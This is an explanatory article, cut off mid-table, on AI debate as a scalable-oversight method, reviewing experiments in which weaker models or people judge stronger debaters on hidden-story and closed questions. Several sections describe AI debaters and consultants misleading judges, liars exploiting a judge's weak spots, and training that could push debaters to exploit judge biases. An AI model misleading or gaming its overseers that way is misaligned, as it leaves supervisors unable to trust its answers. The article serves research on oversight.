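# Weaker AI models as judges in AI debate, and whether human correction survives the change

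## What a debate judge does, and the three jobs a model can take over from a person

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisors cannot find, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, or reasons less well, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The method is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform the people supervising them. It is mainly intended for training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward the debaters learn from.

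The judge in the original proposal was a person. Most experiments now use a smaller language model instead, and in some recent training runs such a model also supplies the reward. This change leaves the written procedure the same, but it replaces a human judgment with, at best, a good estimate of what a well-informed person would decide. How much that matters depends on what the verdict is used for.

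### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to extend training on human feedback to work that people cannot grade unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good performance. For still other tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system might point out the flaws, but its criticism could also be flawed, and so could any criticism of that criticism. In debate, two systems keep criticizing each other's arguments until a person can see which is right.

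In a debate, two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the debate and chooses a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss, and a learning algorithm adjusts each of them to win more often. Both can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, in which case the judge affects the answer only through the behaviour that the rewards produced.

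Debate rests on the premise that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the premise holds, a debater that opens with a false answer can expect to lose, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the one line of dispute that two strong opponents chose to pursue, rather than every fact about both places. The premise depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, because a refutation helps a debater win only if the judge recognises it.

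An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, suggests what a limited judge might be able to decide. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm H, and the question is q. Alone, H can decide problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer x for H to check, H can decide problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent may then attack with y, the first system wins only when some x survives every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and H can decide a larger class still. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, H can decide problems in PSPACE, a far larger class.

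Counting primes shows how this works. One debater claims there are a certain number of primes up to some bound and splits that total between the two halves of the range. The other names the half where the count is wrong. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests only whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies because they assume perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes on the last, easy step.

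An algorithm can judge primes and the rules of Go decide who won, but nobody can write such rules for most of what people want from AI systems. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), human values are too complex for simple rules and too entangled with facts to separate out, so a developer has to ask people about particular cases and train on their answers. Those answers suffer from bias and missing knowledge. Debate was supposed to improve them by letting people decide after hearing the best reasons on each side. The verdict therefore both settled what was true and brought in what people cared about.

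How much each of the two functions matters depends on the type of question. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) formally modeled debate with a judge they described as "typically human", and listed questions it might cover, from systems of equations to restaurants to immigration policy. It is easy to establish who won a debate about equations, but in a debate about restaurants or immigration policy, a misleading argument can persuade the judge to accept a false answer. Replacing the person with a competent machine therefore loses little on equations, while on immigration policy it removes the source of the values that the verdict was supposed to express.

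Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would show belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* added the conjecture that debate would extend the reasoning of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the faults of judges below it. The conjecture applies equally to model judges.

### One question under three procedures

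Experiments compare debate with two simpler procedures, and an invented question shows how the three differ. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent and later takes 20 per cent off the new price. Is the coat back at its old price, or cheaper? It is cheaper, because a price of 100 rises to 120, and 20 per cent off 120 leaves 96.

In *direct answering* the judge receives the question and the two possible answers and decides alone. A hasty judge says "the old price".

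In *consultancy*, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenter normally assigns the answer and runs each question twice, once per side. Suppose the question is whether an item is cheaper or back at its old price after a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent cut. A consultant assigned "cheaper" works through the figures, while one assigned "the old price" claims that the equal percentages cancel out. A judge who asks "20 per cent of what?" may catch the error, but one who does not ask will probably accept it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the person giving the feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for whichever answer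 it would have chosen itself.

In *debate*, the judge hears both sides. The debater defending the old price can still argue that the percentages cancel, but it now has to rebut its opponent's figure of 96. In *open debate*, one debater picks the answer it prefers and the opponent defends the other.

*Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. If a judge gives 200 verdicts on questions like the coat and gets 130 right, judge accuracy is 65 per cent. That figure is useful mainly in comparison with a baseline. Under assigned consultancy, a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50 per cent, because half the consultants are defending a wrong answer. Debate can therefore beat consultancy merely by making a gullible judge more sceptical, and Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy was probably a weak baseline for this reason. Direct answering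 is the harder test, because debate beats it only if the judge is more accurate after hearing the debate than when answering alone.

### Stand-in, source of reward, final decider

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues noted that human time is expensive and suggested that a developer could train a model to predict human verdicts, let it judge most debates, and measure how well its verdicts matched people's by showing them the same debates. Such a judge is narrower than most model judges today. The judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues were general-purpose language models working from a written prompt, and had not been trained on human verdicts about debates. Some later theory still relies on people. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), each query the judge makes during training stands for a question to a human rater, so the number of queries measures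 the human effort that training needs.

A model can take over three different jobs from the human judge.

The most common job is to act as a *stand-in* for people in an experiment. The researcher wants to know whether debate would help a human supervisor and uses a weaker model to find out sooner. Kenton and colleagues chose models for cost and speed, and their study, which covered nine tasks and took about five million model calls, would have been impractical with people. Model judges also make experiments easier to repeat, because another laboratory can rerun an openly available model on the same transcripts. A model also doesn't remember the previous debate, as a person would. To avoid that problem, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, let each human participant judge only one debate. They collected 507 decisions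 from humans and more than 75,000 from models.

A model can also be the *source of reward* in training. Its verdicts then shape another model directly, and they are not claimed to represent any person's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may naturally come to use a previous generation of model to judge the training of the next. This is attractive because people's labels are expensive and often come from a batch collected beforehand, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, while a model can grade every new answer as training produces it. The same passage warns that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

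The third job is *final decider* in deployment. Someone runs a debate on a live question, such as whether a piece of code is safe to execute, and acts on the model's verdict without a person reading the debate. The 2018 scheme did not need this job because its debates could stop when training ended. The job arises when a developer uses debate to check finished systems.

Most of the evidence about model judges comes from stand-in experiments, and a good result there does not by itself show that models can do the other two jobs. It supports a conclusion about people only if people would respond to the same debates in a similar way. Carro and colleagues found a case where testing only models would have led to the wrong conclusion about people. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, while weaker model judges gained nothing comparable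 in most settings and sometimes got worse.

An experiment with fixed debaters measures a judge's accuracy only on the arguments those debaters happened to make, so it cannot show how the judge will do once the debaters are trained. Training pushes their arguments towards whatever wins debates. If a judge is right nine times in ten, the remaining errors may have a recurring cause, such as a preference for long replies, and training can lead debaters to exploit it until the judge is usually wrong.

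The first debate experiment with a machine judge showed, on a small scale, that a liar can still exploit a judge's weak spot even when debate makes the judge much more accurate on average. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when six pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a liar who had to commit to one false label chose them. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the liar's successes clustered on the digits 8 and 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

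The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it prompted its debaters rather than training them, and the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only once training against the judge has converged. Results from stand-in judges can also understate the value of debate. A judge that gains little from debate on ordinary answers might still gain from an opponent's criticism once training has begun to produce misleading ones.

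When a model is the final decider, there is no answer key to check its verdicts against. Experimenters can compute a judge's accuracy because they already know that the coat costs 96. In actual use, people rely on the verdict because nobody has the answer, so a wrong verdict leads to a wrong action and no score reveals the error. The questions may also be unlike those in the experiment, and some will depend on values, where no answer key exists even in principle. High accuracy on questions about the price of a coat is therefore very little evidence that a model can judge debates about immigration policy.

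### Testing oversight with a judge known to be weaker

Researchers can't tell whether oversight worked if nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this problem called *sandwiching*, developed from an earlier, untested proposal. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using debate or some other technique, without expert help. Experts grade the result only at the end. In the standard example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good and bad research, and clinicians then check the advice.

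Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people chatted with a model while answering exam questions and timed reading questions. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had only five people, and the researchers dropped one from each for doing too well unaided, because someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert. The result shows that the design can work, but the groups were too small to give a good estimate of the benefit.

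They had also replaced the experts with an answer key, which is cheaper but limits the method to questions with known answers. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues kept the answer key and replaced the non-experts with weaker language models, which left no people in the sandwiching setup. A person can still fill the non-expert role. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the weak supervisor is a human user who describes the software they want and cannot reliably check the resulting code.

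Once a model takes the non-expert's place, the experimenter has to make sure it is weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues relied on benchmark rankings, an indirect measure of an *ability gap*, in which the debaters can work out things the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues had suggested the easier method of showing the debaters something hidden from the judge. This creates an *information gap*, which is certain to exist and whose size the experimenter can set. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a common version uses short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which the debaters can read and quote from but the judge cannot see.

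## Extractive questions: debates about a text the judge cannot read

The answer to an extractive question lies in a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The debaters therefore have more information than the judge, but they need not reason any better. Most early experiments on debate between language models used these questions, and debate has had its clearest successes on them. It may have succeeded because hearing both sides improved the judge's judgment, or simply because the debaters quoted the lines that the judge was missing.

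### The hidden story and the checked quotation

Most of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about English passages that average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The question writers had read the whole passage, and annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions. Overall human accuracy was 93.5 per cent. Debate researchers use the harder questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all got right without a time limit. They keep two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The stories are mostly old science fiction, whose plots a judge is unlikely to know.

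*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes the arguments that hired writers made for two answers to a question about a story. The question is what mainly concerns an alien ship with human passengers aboard. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the passage where the ship wants a passenger unhurt because "My masters will be displeased". One took the line at face value, and the other inferred that only bounty hunters would insist on undamaged captives. Anyone who has read the story knows that it never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who can't read it has to hear that from a debater and decide whether to believe it.

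Quotations need checking because a debater could otherwise invent passages to support its answer. In the experiments with model debaters, each debater marks the words it claims to quote, and a short program searches the story for that exact string. The judge sees the quotation labeled "verified" if the program finds it and "unverified" if it doesn't, and is instructed to trust only verified quotations. The check covers only wording, so it would pass the line about the displeased masters for both debaters, and it cannot detect that a debater stopped quoting just before the passage began to contradict its answer.

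### Human judges in 2022 and 2023

In the first debates on these stories, people filled every role, and the arguments did not help the judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid experienced writers to argue for one answer in at most 500 characters and to attach up to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the full story, so the design limited their access to the text but did not hide it. They saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with excerpts and arguments. They were most accurate with the excerpts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

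Neither writer in that study answered the other, and judges may have needed rebuttals. The two-turn study tested this by adding a counter-argument against each side, and it gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each verdict. They chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8 per cent with opening arguments added, and 72.2 per cent with counter-arguments as well. When Parrish and colleagues rewarded judges more strongly for abstaining in doubt, the share of wrong verdicts was 13.3 per cent with the full exchange and 13.7 per cent without it. None of these differences between seeing and not seeing the arguments was statistically significant.

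*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed several things at once and obtained a positive result. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges saw the story only in quotations. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop.

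The scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and short debates. A judge received log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who stopped immediately at even odds scored −1, and one who became certain of the right answer after two extensions scored −0.1. Without the length penalty, the judge could have prolonged the debate until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

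Human judges were right in 84 per cent of human debates and 74 per cent of human consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. The comparison was imperfectly controlled because the team added consultancy partway through the study and the pool of debaters changed over the months.

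When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted sparingly, often repeated quotations it had already used, and was bad at misleading judges. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent if it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Adding an opponent helps only when a consultant can mislead the judge, and in 2023 GPT-4, as prompted here, rarely did.

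### The same debates before model judges and human judges

A few months later, models could argue well enough, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates between language models with both model and human judges. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried an ability gap, with Claude 2 judging the stronger GPT-4 on exam questions, and found no improvement. Their debaters also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. The later debates used questions about a long story, which gives the debater defending the wrong answer something to quote. Because the story was hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues could use their strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo, as both debater and judge.

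Each debate ran for three rounds of at most 150 words per debater. A consultant had 300 words per round, so that both procedures gave the judge the same amount to read. In every round, a debater drafted 16 arguments, and a copy of the judge's model, which also could not see the story, picked the most convincing one. Thirty recruits trained as human judges, and the 21 who stayed on gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test.

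| Procedure | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | about 89% |

The last human figure comes from the original QuALITY annotators, and Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure on their own questions, which were more strictly filtered. The 48 per cent in the first row is close to chance for two answers, which suggests that the model judges did not remember the stories from their training data. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered about 60 per cent of the accuracy that model judges lost by not having the text.

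Debate raised the accuracy of both model and human judges by 28 points over direct answering, although the human baseline comes from a different set of 24 questions. Under consultancy, model judges scored 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent they would have scored by always believing the consultant. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge sided with the consultant roughly 90 per cent of the time. People were harder to fool, so debate's advantage over consultancy was only 10 points with human judges, compared with 22 with model judges. An experiment that used only model judges would have correctly found that debate beats consultancy but overstated the advantage by a factor of two.

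People were also better than model judges at knowing when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues kept only human verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the debate questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94 per cent. Model judges were consistently overconfident. They also favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Letting the judge question the debaters left human accuracy unchanged and made model judges less accurate.

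Khan and colleagues compared how persuasive 20 debaters were by entering them in a tournament and giving each an Elo rating, the measure of relative strength used in chess. The debaters were built from several models and chose among different numbers of drafts. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). The GPT-4-Turbo debater that chose among 16 drafts was rated 141, so it should beat the reference debater, rated 0, about 69 per cent of the time.

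The judge was more accurate when two copies of a higher-rated debater argued against each other, because persuasive skill helped a debater defend either answer but helped more when the answer was correct. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. The 2018 proposal would predict this pattern if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The finding supports debate as a training method only indirectly. Picking the best of 16 drafts puts far less pressure on a judge than training does, and all the debaters had already received training that encourages honesty. The judge's excessive trust in consultants probably made the decline in consultancy steeper, though *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that debate kept its positive trend when researchers trained both the debaters and a better-calibrated judge. Model judges' ratings were also a poor guide to human judgments.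 Human judges found a version of Claude 2.1 and a version of GPT-3.5 about equally persuasive, although the model judges had rated them 139 points apart.

### Nine tasks and four judges

All of this evidence came from one dataset. Kenton and colleagues extended the evidence to nine tasks. They sampled 128 questions per task and reduced every question to two possible answers.

| Type | Task | Questions | What only the debaters see |
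|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | The story |
| Extractive | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | The article |
| Extractive | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| Closed | MMLU | School and college exam questions | Nothing |
| Closed | GSM8KQA | School mathematics, with short programs as answers | Nothing |
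| Closed | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | Nothing |
| Closed | GPQA | The same kind of science questions, without the explanation | Nothing |
| Multimodal | MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played every debater and consultant in the main experiments. Each debate ran for three rounds, and in each round the debaters argued for their assigned answers using the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On extractive tasks, the debaters had the same kind of quotation checker as in the earlier study, except that the prompt asked for a "passage" instead of a "quote", because models asked for a "quote" tended to look only for lines of dialogue.

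The QuALITY result also held for the other extractive tasks. GPT-3.5 and both Gemini judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or when they answered alone without the text. Gemma 7B did no better with a debate than without one. On closed questions, debate was at best slightly better than direct answering.

Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when Kenton and colleagues gave it the text. A small model that gained nothing from a debate about an article could still read the article and answer. Showing the judge the text was therefore better supervision than debate for these tasks, and only the experimenters' rule against it prevented its use.

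On extractive tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. Under these conditions, open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than open debate, because the opposing debater sometimes talked the judge out of a correct answer. But when the model chose the wrong answer, the judge caught the error far more often in open debate. The better procedure depends on how often the stronger model is wrong and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

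### Better judging, or delivery of missing passages

Evidence from the earlier experiments mostly contradicts the claim, often made in defence of hiding the text, that doing so isolates the judge's reasoning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY, argues that a judge without the text must decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments", so the outcome depends more on reasoning skill.

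The most direct test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could only quote, could only argue, or could do both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, much less accurate when the debaters also argued, and least accurate with arguments alone. Any argument in the debaters' own words helped the side defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because quotation with commentary is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

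Human judges behaved in much the same way. The one-turn study of 2022 had already found that excerpts raised accuracy and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, and 81 per cent of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67 per cent of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. An invalid inference by the judge contributed to 2 per cent of the wrong judgments. If judges so rarely fail by reasoning badly, such experiments are a weak test of how well they reason.

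Rebuttal also seems to have contributed little. The model judges of 2024 were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. Debaters cannot answer each other in their opening statements, so the gain must have come from what each side put forward at the start. Kenton and colleagues drew the same inference about QuALITY, and noted that pointing out flaws in an opponent's case is supposed to be central to debate.

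Delivering passages to the judge does not fully explain debate's advantage, because consultants deliver them too. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed on average 5.8 per cent of the story and human debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. The choice of passages mattered more than the amount. A consultant with the wrong answer can quote many passages but omit the line that refutes it, and in 52 per cent of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had failed to extract such evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that line. Michael and colleagues also suggested that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent leaves it unchallenged. This would improve how judges evaluate claims as well as which passages they see, but the study did not test the hypothesis separately.

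The judge's own ability still matters. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B's failure suggests that a judge below some minimum ability cannot use even well-chosen passages. But the judge mainly needs to recognise which quotation settles the question, a skill it would also use if it read the story itself.

A recent experiment without any debate suggests that access to a source still matters more than ability in much stronger models. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three model judges looked for errors in written answers, once with the source text and once without. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, scored 0.119 lower without the source than a mid-tier judge did with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the source, the judges also marked 73 to 80 per cent of the text of error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25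 to 57 per cent when they had it. The errors contradicted the source but left the answers internally consistent, so the judges could not find them by reading the answers alone. Three judges are too few to show that greater ability could never make up the difference, but the result suggests why a few relevant lines can raise a model judge's accuracy from chance to 76 per cent.

On present evidence, debate helps on extractive questions mostly by giving the judge evidence from a text it cannot read. A single adviser cannot be trusted to do this, and two opponents with access to the same text select better evidence than one advocate does. For model judges, the arguments around that evidence appear to have done more harm than good.

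### What hiding a text can and cannot model

Extractive experiments are a good model of how some future supervision will work. An AI system may have read every document in a lawsuit or every file in a large program, while its supervisor has time for only a few pages. The supervisor could understand the material, and can check whether a cited page contains the quoted words. A second system that has read the same documents and competes to win the debate is then a sensible safeguard against selective quotation.

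Extractive debates do not model a debater that reasons better than its judge. In every extractive experiment, the judge could have done the task if given the text, as the accuracies of judges who read it confirm. Giving a judge all the relevant material might not help with a superhuman debater, whose advantage could lie in a long derivation or in judgment formed over more cases than any person has seen. Michael and colleagues described the gap between debater and judge in their own experiment as a limited notion of expertise, and left open how debate would fare with larger gaps in knowledge or with differences in reasoning and persuasive skill.

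The quotation checker is a second artificial aid. It gives the judge facts that neither debater can forge, and Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to settings that have one. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a consistent alternative story, and the judge would have no way to expose it. Khan and colleagues expected other fields to have substitutes, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics, but they also noted that a model may know things from training that it cannot cite and no tool can easily verify. Kenton and colleagues thought such a checker might be unrealistic for the situations that scalable oversight is meant to address.

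Fiction also removes the judge's prior opinions. In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Irving and colleagues had feared belief bias in human judges, but it has little effect when nobody has a view about an alien ship. A judge of a political or medical question would start with convictions, and one with relevant knowledge could ignore the debate and answer from memory, which is impossible when the story is hidden. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the 2024 study with model and human judges, accepted in an online discussion that debate over hidden passages is a narrow test and that the field needed results from other domains.

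## Mathematical and other closed questions: debates where nothing is hidden

On a closed question, the judge reads everything the debaters read, so any advantage the debaters have must come from greater ability. Either they learned more in training or they can carry out reasoning that the judge gets wrong. Irving and colleagues had this situation in mind when they proposed debate.

The ability gap between judge and debaters varies by question, because the judge can answer some questions without help. Direct answering is therefore a strong baseline on closed questions, although its accuracy was close to chance when the judge could not see the story.

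Mathematics offers the clearest reason to expect that debate could still help. Solutions are often long and technical, and checking a whole one takes a lot of work. But *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that people can often check a claim about a single error, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, even when they cannot verify the whole solution. A judge who would never have found the bad step may be able to confirm it once an opponent identifies it. In the debate about counting primes, the judge likewise tests only one number.

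### The tasks, and a debate about bread rolls

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used five sets of closed questions and one set of questions about images. They built the mathematical set, GSM8KQA, from school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem. The researchers ran them and kept one that produced the known answer and one that produced a different answer, so the wrong option is a mistake the model actually made.

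The logic puzzles in PrOntoQA give made-up facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask whether a conclusion follows. Both options are chains of reasoning, and the wrong one is a copy of the right one with "is" and "is not" swapped. MMLU pairs the correct answer to an exam question with a random wrong one. Kenton and colleagues left out its business ethics questions because many have no clearly correct answer. The remaining closed question sets are TruthfulQA, on common falsehoods, and GPQA, on very hard science. Of the four judges, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read the images in MMMU.

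A debate on GSM8KQA might involve a problem like this invented one. A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each, sells three quarters of the rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does it fill? One program takes a quarter of 96, divides by 6, and returns 4. The other divides three quarters of 96 by 6 instead and returns 12.

In the first round, the debaters, called Alice and Bob in the study, write at the same time. Alice explains that 24 rolls remain after the sale and fill four bags. Bob correctly calculates that three quarters of 96 is 72 and that 72 divided by 6 is 12. In the second round, each is told to look for the biggest flaws in the other's argument, and Alice points out that Bob has packed the rolls the bakery sold. In the third round, each replies to the other's criticism, and Bob might insist that "the rest" means the rolls just mentioned. The judge reads at most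 900 words and picks a program. It cannot run either program, and no checker labels any claim as verified.

A judge who can solve the problem alone gains nothing from this exchange and might be talked out of the right answer. A judge who would have made Bob's mistake needs only Alice's one sentence about the sold rolls, because exactly one of the two programs is right. In ordinary use, there may be only one answer to judge. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues had the judge decide whether a single final answer was correct. They noted that a judge who finds a flawed step may then have to work out the answer independently, since flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Two-option questions therefore make the judge's job easier than it would be in much real supervision.

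### Four judges compared with direct answering

Gemini 1.5 Pro again played all the debaters. The results on closed questions differed from judge to judge.

| Model judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging its own equals | Lower |

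The *p*-values come from a paired permutation test on all the closed tasks together. For each question, the test randomly chooses whether to swap the judge's results with and without a debate. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 this happened in about one round in 27 (*p* = 0.037). This is weak evidence because it is the lowest of four *p*-values. If debate made no difference to any judge and the four tests were independent, at least one would give a *p*-value of 0.037 or lower about 14 per cent of the time.

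Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had roughly equal ability as judges, and concluded that debate brought a small benefit or none. They set Gemini 1.5 Pro aside because using a judge as able as the debaters does not test the supervision of stronger systems. This reason is sound and does not depend on the result. They discounted Gemma 7B because they thought it was probably too weak to learn much from any procedure. This is less convincing, because Gemma 7B had the largest ability gap to bridge, and debate is meant to help when the gap is large. As on the extractive tasks, its result suggests that judges need a minimum ability, but four judges are too few to show where that minimum lies.

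On the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only possible judge, so there was no ability gap. Its accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy alone (*p* = 0.11). The comparison with consultancy is unclear. According to the study's main text, consultancy was significantly worse than the other procedures on this task, but the appendix excludes the image task from the list of significant differences between debate and consultancy.

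To find out how debates fail, Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. Twelve used logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, and in 11 of those the judge itself made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. When human judges chose the wrong side in debates about stories they couldn't read, they had seldom made an invalid inference, but often they had never seen the line that would have settled the question. Some of this difference may come from comparing people with a model.

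The 12 debates from TruthfulQA failed for more varied reasons. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing the reading that suited it. In two more, that debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In another two, the debater with the right answer argued poorly. The judge made a logical mistake in one, and the last depended on outside facts that the judge could not check. Better judging could not have fixed all of these errors, because an ambiguous question may have no single right answer.

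### Why a consultant with an assigned answer is a weak rival

Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks. Earlier experiments had shown this only for stories hidden from the judge. The margin is less impressive than it looks, because an assigned consultant can do more harm on closed questions than on those stories.

Let *a* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from a consultant, and *b* the share of wrong answers it accepts. With equal numbers of each, judge accuracy is

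½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

Suppose a judge can answer 75 per cent of a set of exam questions alone. A persuasive consultant, arguing for right and wrong answers equally often, gets it to accept 95 per cent of the right ones and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 65 per cent. This could hardly happen when the questions are about a story hidden from the judge, because it starts near 50 per cent and has little accuracy to lose. On closed questions, a consultant can talk the judge out of answers it would have got right alone, so debate can beat consultancy just by lowering the judge's accuracy less.

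One of the study's sample consultancies, on a TruthfulQA question, shows why questioning a consultant is a poor substitute for having an opponent. The question was how many years ago an AI first beat a professional at Go. The consultant claimed that this happened in 1996. The judge asked for a source and the names of the program and the player, and the consultant began its reply by stressing that the history of Go programs extends well beyond AlphaGo's famous victory. The judge could press for details but had no way to look them up. An opponent would have had a strong incentive to attack a claim about a match with no named players.

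The equal split also exaggerates how often a capable model would be wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the closed questions itself, it chose correctly 84 per cent of the time. But the companies that made these models had trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful, which might be more misleading as both consultants and debaters.

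### Changes to the procedure that made little difference

A poor choice of settings might have hidden a real benefit, so Kenton and colleagues changed the settings one at a time.

| Change | Effect on judge accuracy |
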